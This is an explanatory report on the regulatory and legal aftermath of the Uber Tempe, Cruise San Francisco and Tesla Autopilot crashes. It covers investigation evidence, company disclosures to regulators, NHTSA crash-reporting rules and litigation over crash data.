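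Uber built in the one-second hold because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The hold applied in emergencies, which they defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking force to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the hold began. After the hold, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

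Removing the hold would probably not have saved Herzberg. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limit on how fast braking force could build up, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. For the car to stop in time, the software had to recognise earlier that she was crossing.

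### How investigators knew

Most of this timeline comes from Uber's log, which was unusually detailed. It recorded the sensor detections, each object's label and predicted path, and the manoeuvres the car planned. This comes close to level 4 on the IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators, at which a log includes the reasons for a machine's decisions. Investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software, because the labels and paths alone did not show why the predictions kept restarting.

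Investigators could check part of Uber's log independently. Volvo's control modules had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the speeds and movements matched Uber's. The Volvo module that normally records emergency braking was empty, because the car switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance functions whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route. Three records contradicted her. The inward-facing camera had filmed her taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The tablet's log contained no input from her for the last 19 minutes. Tempe police also obtained records from streaming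 companies, which showed that her account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., including at 9:58, when the crash happened.

The video of the road misleadingly makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. Four nights after the crash, police and NTSB investigators returned to the site under the same lighting. An officer in dark clothes stood at the edge of the road with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the Volvo slowly towards her could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

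Investigators needed time to interpret even the log. According to WJCT, the preliminary findings said the system labelled Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the final report, the first label is a vehicle, and the labels then switch back and forth. The correction matters because the system lost an object's history each time it changed the label, so it lost Herzberg's more often than the preliminary findings implied.

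Herzberg's blood test showed a high level of methamphetamine, but investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. Uber never tested Vasquez for drugs, although its policy required a test after a crash. A police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test.

The investigation also depended on Uber having recorded a great deal of data and being willing to share it. NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still maintained in August 2026, notes that no rule requires cars to record how an automated driving system operates. Had Uber kept only the dashcam video, the most natural conclusion would have been that nobody could have seen Herzberg in time.

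### What an auditor could have found in early 2018

If Arizona had sent an auditor to Uber's Tempe depot a few weeks before the crash, the organisation would have been the easiest part to assess. Uber's self-driving division had more than a thousand employees but no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The company had no safety management system, meaning standing procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks.

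The auditor would also have learned that Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that simplified the note-taking and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Drivers now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside them to notice if they looked away for longer.

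Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers usually reviewed the footage only after somebody reported a problem. Even these occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. An auditor who knew about these 18 drivers could have asked for footage from a few dozen randomly chosen shifts. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of her.

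An auditor would have needed more skill to uncover how the software treated pedestrians. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, though the company trained its drivers for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way on the road. An auditor who compared the training manual with the software's list of pedestrian goals would have found the gap from those documents alone.

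A track test might have missed this failure. If the software consistently classified someone as a pedestrian, it could predict a crossing from that person's speed and direction, so it might have passed a test with a dummy walking alone. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, and the software kept changing its label for her. To reproduce the failure, the auditor would have had to choose an object that was hard to classify.

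Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Uber's software replaced only some of the disabled functions.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supplied better evidence by driving a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the same speed as the Tempe car. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between its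 system and Volvo's by moving its own radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

None of this broke a vehicle rule. Federal safety standards did not require emergency braking, so Uber could legally turn it off. Arizona required a written statement only from developers testing cars with nobody inside, and had no process for checking whether the statements were true. Uber did not have to submit anything because Vasquez was in the driver's seat.

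California, by contrast, required a permit and reviewed each application. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary version four months after the crash. The NTSB preferred both approaches to Arizona's but acknowledged that nobody had studied whether such state rules made testing safer.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event turned out tend to judge it more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias is a serious reason not to treat an accident report as proof that an earlier audit was bad, or that a missing audit would have prevented the accident. Investigators start from the collision and work back to the few weaknesses that led to it. An auditor in February 2018 would have faced all of Uber's weaknesses, most of which never hurt anyone, and would not have known which to put first.

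Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, invited this objection in a statement added to the report, where he wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He was probably right about the general hazard, a distracted driver supervising imperfect software, but it is more doubtful that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence.

One safeguard is to count as foreseeable only what somebody had written down, or could have observed, before the crash. Several of Uber's weaknesses meet that standard. The company knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, because it trained for them. It knew that drivers used their phones, because it had dismissed some for doing so. Psychologists had shown decades earlier that the more rarely a machine fails, the less likely the people monitoring it are to notice when it does. The NTSB calls this automation complacency.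 In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, it had asked carmakers for better ways to check that drivers were paying attention.

Other details became clear only after the crash. Nobody is known to have predicted that the software would keep changing its label for a woman with a bicycle until about a second before impact. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in ten years, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

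Uber's accident record could even have misled an auditor. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Someone who studied that list in early 2018 might reasonably have worried about needless braking, which the one-second hold was meant to reduce. The NTSB accepts that a brief hold can be reasonable in a system still under development, but it objects to combining the hold with so few other protections.

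The case for a prior audit therefore rests mainly on the missing protections. An auditor could expect experimental software to fail without foreseeing how, and could then ask what would happen when it did. Uber relied on one driver, whom almost nobody checked. This argument would have been just as strong on 17 March, the day before the crash. It does not prove that an audit would have saved Herzberg, since Uber might have responded only by sending drivers a stricter memo about phones.

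### The Board, the prosecutors and Uber

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. By the Board's analysis, an attentive driver would probably have avoided or softened the collision, but simulations and tests suggest that Volvo's emergency braking would have done so too. It is therefore partly a matter of convention whether an investigator puts the driver's inattention or the lack of emergency braking first.

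Under its regulations, the Board does not assign fault or decide anyone's rights or liabilities. Federal law also bars any part of its accident reports from evidence in a civil claim for damages. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all took part in the investigation as parties, and, as in aviation, keeping it separate from liability gave them less reason to hold back. The protection is limited, because the Board describes the bar as covering civil damages claims and does not mention criminal trials. A report that opens with one person's failure also reads very much like blame, even though the regulations rule out assigning fault.

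No civil jury had to decide who was responsible, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported.

The criminal investigation was separate. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Polk gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she found the evidence too weak or thought criminal law was poorly suited to a company's accumulated bad decisions. Her letter came eight months before the Board published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

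Polk sent the question of Vasquez's liability back to Maricopa County and asked for more evidence. She thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and wanted an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when. The Board's investigators had asked nearly the same question to find out whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, while a prosecutor needed the answer to decide whether Vasquez had been criminally careless.

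Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. KTNV reported that the charge carried at least a year in prison and that Vasquez had told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much responsibility a human supervisor bears when the machine fails.

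That question is hard to answer because Vasquez knew the rule about phones and broke it for most of the drive, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, alone and almost unchecked. On the same road earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB describes long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". For an accident investigator, that is a reason to redesign the job. In a criminal court it could reduce her blame, but she still chose to stream a television show. Prosecuting only the driver also left Uber with no criminal penalty, although it had far more power to prevent the next crash.

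Uber was the first to use the facts. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an external review alongside its own. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A camera now sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked to soften a collision it could not avoid. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development team.

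At the Board's request, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber's engineers already knew the scenario, so a test on crossings they had not seen would have given stronger evidence.

Uber resumed testing after nine months, while the Board took twenty months to report and the criminal case lasted more than five years. Uber could move quickly because it needed only its own decision to resume and a permit from Pennsylvania. In 2020 it announced the sale of its entire self-driving division to Aurora, a start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

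### What became of the recommendations

The Board made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish its safety management system, and it asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to do the same. The other two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, and concerned safety self-assessments.

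A safety self-assessment is a report in which a developer describes how it handles twelve subjects, from detecting objects to recording data. From 2017, NHTSA invited developers to write these reports but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Uber published its own in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) likened the arrangement to letting children mark their own homework. The Board wanted NHTSA to require the reports from anyone testing on public roads and to judge whether each developer had adequate safeguards, including checks that safety drivers were paying attention.

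NHTSA declined in March 2020, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary system was the quickest route to transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). The first argument is reasonable, because approving reports without a sound way to judge them would be a formality, but it applies mainly to the software. NHTSA did not need an industry consensus to ask whether a company had a safety plan or how often it reviewed the footage of its drivers.

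The Transportation Department must answer the Board's recommendations in writing but need not adopt them, as the Eno Center for Transportation explains. The Board repeated its request in *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In August 2026, the Board's web page on these investigations still listed no closing date for either recommendation to NHTSA, although the Board had closed the one to Uber in April 2024. According to the page, the self-assessments are voluntary and unevaluated, and many lack meaningful safety information.

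In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed another voluntary programme for developers, called AV STEP. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the agency cited comments in its notice from companies suggesting that few would take part, and from safety advocates who feared that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. The Board had found much the same weaknesses in the self-assessments seven years earlier.

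NHTSA now plans to test the cars themselves. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and ways to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. That September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announced a strategy that also promises the first federal standards for automated vehicle competency. Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for these vehicles.

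Such tests could answer NHTSA's 2020 objection, because they would give everyone a common measure. A well-chosen test might have caught the flaw in the Tempe software if someone had thought to include a pedestrian with a bicycle. It would not have revealed the unwatched recordings or the empty passenger seat. Those are failings in how a company runs its tests, and the Board had asked for evaluated self-assessments to find such failings while the software was still unfinished.

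## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: evidence owed to regulators

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber had kept a detailed log and shared it. In San Francisco in October 2023, regulators had to judge Cruise's fleet of driverless taxis largely from what the company told them. At first, Cruise did not tell them that one of its cars had dragged a woman about 20 feet (6 metres) after running her over and stopping.

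Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), operated the cars and had developed their automated driving system. The most detailed account is in Cruise's (2024) filing to California's utilities regulator, which contains two reports that the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. Cruise blacked out many passages of Exponent's report before releasing it.

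### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman stepped into a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and fell in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

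The Cruise car braked to a halt with the woman underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her until it stopped for good, 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. It made this final stop because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop, and not because the software had recognised a person. Without the wheel mismatch, the car might have gone on looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

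Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. The figures support the second claim, because a driver surprised at night typically needs two to three seconds to respond and would then have needed more than a second to brake, but only 2.9 seconds were available.

They support the first claim less well. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Software designed to brake for a collision in the next lane might therefore have done so in time. Cruise's software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, and Exponent lists the failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor. When Cruise announced the findings, it left out the consultants'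 caution and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, a Cruise car either stayed where it was or pulled over out of traffic. According to Cruise's recall report, the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software registered a side impact, which called for the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

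To locate the impact, the software checked where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying on the road with only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view of the lidar sensors. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car. Exponent calls this error the root cause of the dragging.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to move. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. If either the tracking data or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

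After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, Cruise's software classified her inconsistently, as Uber's had classified Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Exponent found that the inconsistency did not affect what happened after the impact, because Cruise's software responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. That precaution did not help once the software had misjudged her location.

Pulling over was meant to reduce risk. A car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash, and California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state for when something goes wrong. Moving out of traffic is usually safer than blocking it, but not when someone is under the car. Since moving by mistake can kill someone and staying put by mistake causes a traffic jam, a better rule would have kept the car still after any impact with a person until someone had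 checked underneath. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but they intervened only after the final stop.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect, and this one was a software update. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

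### What Cruise knew, and whom it told

Evidence of the dragging existed from the start. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. By 2:14 a.m. Cruise's computers had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole event, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this to a chat channel that included 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

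Those leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the crash and did not mention the Nissan. They decided not to correct Cruise's public statement, which omitted the dragging. Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

| Audience | What Cruise did on 3 October | Complete video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m.; the picture kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging | Sent at 1:40 p.m. the same day |
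| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Meeting at 11:30 a.m.; most Cruise attendees said they showed the complete video, the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop; no mention of the dragging | Sent on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m.; a Cruise employee says he offered the video, the commission's analyst denies it; no mention of the dragging | Sent on 19 October |
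| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Video call at 3:30 p.m.; officials noticed the car move again, and Cruise confirmed it | Shown several times during the call |
| Reporters | A clip that ended before the dragging | Not shown |

Cruise's staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions, which they called letting "the video speak for itself". The connection worked throughout only at the meeting with the city departments, where officials immediately asked about the second movement. Two of the Cruise employees present had never seen the whole video, and one of them compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The lack of questions at the earlier meetings should therefore have warned Cruise that its regulators had not seen the dragging, but nobody called them back to explain.

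Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It noted that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video within hours and showed it to the city, which would make little sense if the company meant to hide something. But notes from the preparation for the NHTSA call record that Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about the movement, but did not raise it. Interviewees also gave second-hand accounts of relief after the DMV meeting, one of which included the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

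Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which video he had played to the DMV. The firm considered the dispute over the video beside the point, because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud whatever was on the screen. This is a sensible standard of candour, under which an operator that knows the most important fact about a crash must state it rather than leave a regulator to find it.

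The written reports were worse than the meetings. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's first report, filed at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, left out the dragging. Cruise had given the job to a paralegal, who said he had not heard about the dragging, though some of the lawyers involved did know. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misread a reply about the woman's medical condition to mean there was nothing new, and left the dragging out of the second report too. Cruise did not describe the car's movement in a report to NHTSA under the crash-reporting rules until 3 November, after GM had pressed it to.

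### The sanctions

| Authority | Legal basis | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, October 2023 | California Code of Regulations, title 13, section 227.42: danger to people on public roads, and an omission that made testing an unreasonable risk | Suspension of driverless permits |
| CPUC, December 2023 | Order to show cause, alleging incomplete information and misleading public comments | Possible fine of $1.5 million; Cruise offered $75,000 |
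| NHTSA, September 2024 | Federal vehicle safety law, 49 U.S.C. 30165 and 30166: incomplete crash reports | Civil penalty of $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | Criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | Fine of $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The DMV based the suspension on the car's behaviour and Cruise's silence about it. The department treated the silence as a danger to the public in itself, because it could not assess the fleet without the facts. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver. It soon halted its driverless cars in other states as well, and in December it cut its workforce by 24%.

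The CPUC objected that Cruise had taken until 19 October to give it a full account, yet had claimed publicly to have shared information "proactively". Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay much less. A judge at the commission refused Cruise's request for mediation and ordered the company to submit the proposed settlement with Quinn Emanuel's report attached.

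NHTSA's *Consent Order* settled the civil case over the first two crash reports. Cruise also had to amend four older reports that lacked necessary details. Every 90 days it had to report how far its cars had driven in each postcode area, what had changed in the software, which traffic laws the cars had broken and how the company measured safety. This reporting resembles in-service monitoring, the continuous collection and reporting of safety data from machines in use, except that Cruise still compiled the data itself.

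The criminal case was about the same omission. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to agreed terms. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

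That admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since the lawyers were describing what the evidence showed about Cruise's employees, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. NHTSA received the complete video about an hour before the first report arrived, but the written account was still legally false because it omitted information the form required.

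### The Standing General Order

Cruise had to file those reports under NHTSA's June 2021 Standing General Order, which applies to companies that NHTSA names, not to private owners. The named companies include operators of automated vehicles and manufacturers of automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human keeps watch. The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must report even unverified allegations, including those it has read in the press.

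NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or transport to hospital | Report within one day, update after ten | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Same deadlines, if the crash involved one | Within five days, if a vehicle struck one |
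| Airbag deployment alone | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days for both kinds of system | Within five days for automated driving systems only |
| Other crashes with an automated driving system | All, monthly | Monthly, if property damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
| New information | Update on anything material | Update on listed items only, including the narrative |

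NHTSA gave its reasons for lengthening the one-day deadline in a 2026 filing, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. This last argument is weak, because Cruise called NHTSA on the morning of 3 October and the call left the agency uninformed. A longer deadline may still produce better reports, but it would not necessarily have helped here, since Cruise's second report repeated the omission a week later.

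Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport.

The order was issued in April 2025 and runs for three years. In a 2026 filing, NHTSA asks for a three-year extension of the separate clearance it needs to collect the information, and estimates that the work will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency had earlier announced a proposal to make the order a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

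NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the name or version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and the narrative. The narrative matters most, because it is where a company would have to write that its car had moved off again with someone underneath. If NHTSA agreed to withhold the narrative, the public would learn that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian but might not learn that it had then dragged the person.

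The published data have other weaknesses. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. Its charts also use only the latest version of each report. This is sensible for counting crashes, but it doesn't show how often companies had to correct their reports.

### Relying on the operator's data

A regulator that audits a fleet after deployment usually starts from the operator's records and can request only those it knows exist. On 10 October the DMV requested footage from nine cameras, starting a minute before the crash. Cruise showed it a compilation from six cameras that left out the lower front views, which showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. DMV officials noticed something was missing and insisted on the original footage.

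The police had been in a similar position on the night of the crash. They let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in return for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging.

Outside sources filled some of the gaps. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and the public from *Forbes*, which quoted a city politician on 6 October. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents and said that two came from the company's reports and two from public reports. City streets have many witnesses and phone cameras, but a regulator could not count on such help with a machine in a warehouse or a private home.

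Giving regulators direct access to data would reduce this dependence. Cruise's car had marked the crash video as high priority, and the file was ready before any of the meetings. If the system had automatically sent each regulator a copy, they could have watched it before anyone from Cruise spoke to them. NHTSA found the dragging in the video it received and raised it with Cruise on 13 October.

A video cannot show why a car moved, however. Exponent had to spend several days at Cruise, use the company's own software tools and interview its engineers to trace the error to the tracking data and the map. It also warned that it could not guarantee that Cruise had supplied complete data. A regulator with direct access would need staff who could do similar work, and a legal right to question engineers.

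Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets. The published version of Exponent's report omits most of the detail on how Cruise's software perceives and plans, which competitors would like to have. This worry is a reason to limit what is published, but a regulator can still hold the full data in confidence and publish the cause of a crash. The published version of Exponent's report explains the cause even with those details removed.

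Privacy is a stronger objection to continuous access, because robotaxi cameras film everyone on the street and a live feed to the government would amount to surveillance. Limiting access to a short period around each crash, as the DMV did in its request, would avoid most of that surveillance. The footage also showed a badly injured woman, and according to interviewees, Cruise's chief executive did not want the media to show her injuries. That was a good reason to withhold the footage from the press, but Cruise could still have said that the car had moved.

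Penalties for omission avoid both problems because they require no new data flow. Under the 2025 order, the maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23. At the 2025 rate, the maximum penalty would be about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid, although the consent order does not show how the parties set the amount. That sum is small compared with the loss of a permit to operate in California. Britain's 2024 Act on automated vehicles goes further by making it a crime to withhold safety information.

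Penalties work only if somebody discovers the omission, so they can supplement data access but not replace it. They also need to fall on people who know the facts. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report. On 3 October 2023, the employee who wrote the report did not know about the dragging, and none of the colleagues who knew added it.

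## A Tesla crash before a jury: what a court asks of the record

Regulators in San Francisco could request only the Cruise records they knew about. People who sue a carmaker have the same problem, but a judge can order the company to search its files and penalise it if it disobeys. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important record of a fatal crash surfaced five and a half years later, on a computer part that the police had kept.

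On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watch. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

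### The claims and Tesla's defence

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla under strict product liability, which requires plaintiffs to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injuries, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of their four claims in June 2025 (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The other two, for defective design and failure to warn, went to a jury.

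The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on roads it was not meant for, it checked for hands on the wheel but not for eyes on the road, and it did not brake for hazards outside the car's lane. Florida courts apply two tests to such claims. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under both, courts judge the product by what was technically possible when the manufacturer made it.

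Tesla responded that McGee caused the crash. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking", and told police that he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that watching for stop signs was his job. Autopilot's cruise control would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was overriding it by pressing the accelerator. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that any other car would also have kept going, because McGee's foot on the pedal was an instruction to "go".

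The plaintiffs' own experts conceded much of this. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that Alan Moore, an accident-reconstruction engineer, never concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated, and that Mary Cummings accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign and crashed.

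The plaintiffs replied that McGee had relied on the car. He testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked vehicle. Pressing the accelerator had cancelled the cruise control's braking but left the automatic steering on, so the car stayed in its lane while he looked at the floor. The dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. According to the court's summary of the agreed facts, the only other alert in the remaining 66 seconds was a visual one when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. If both accounts are right, most of those warnings came more than a minute before the crash.

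### The missing snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla bundles its data into a file that the company calls a snapshot. Electrek (2025), a news site that has been sharply critical of Tesla over this case, reports that McGee's car sent Tesla a snapshot containing video, sensor readings and other data within about three minutes. Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice, and it left Tesla, whose product was under suspicion, with the only easily accessible copy by the time the police investigation began.

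About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's touchscreen and Autopilot computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

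The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023 through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence on request. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's explanation of what went wrong. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system unpacks it, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them by two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both identifiers, found some video and log data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

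In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla then proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because starting the computer could trigger software updates and overwrite the file. The two sides agreed on terms for him to examine the data. In October, at a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory, an exact duplicate that leaves the original untouched. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

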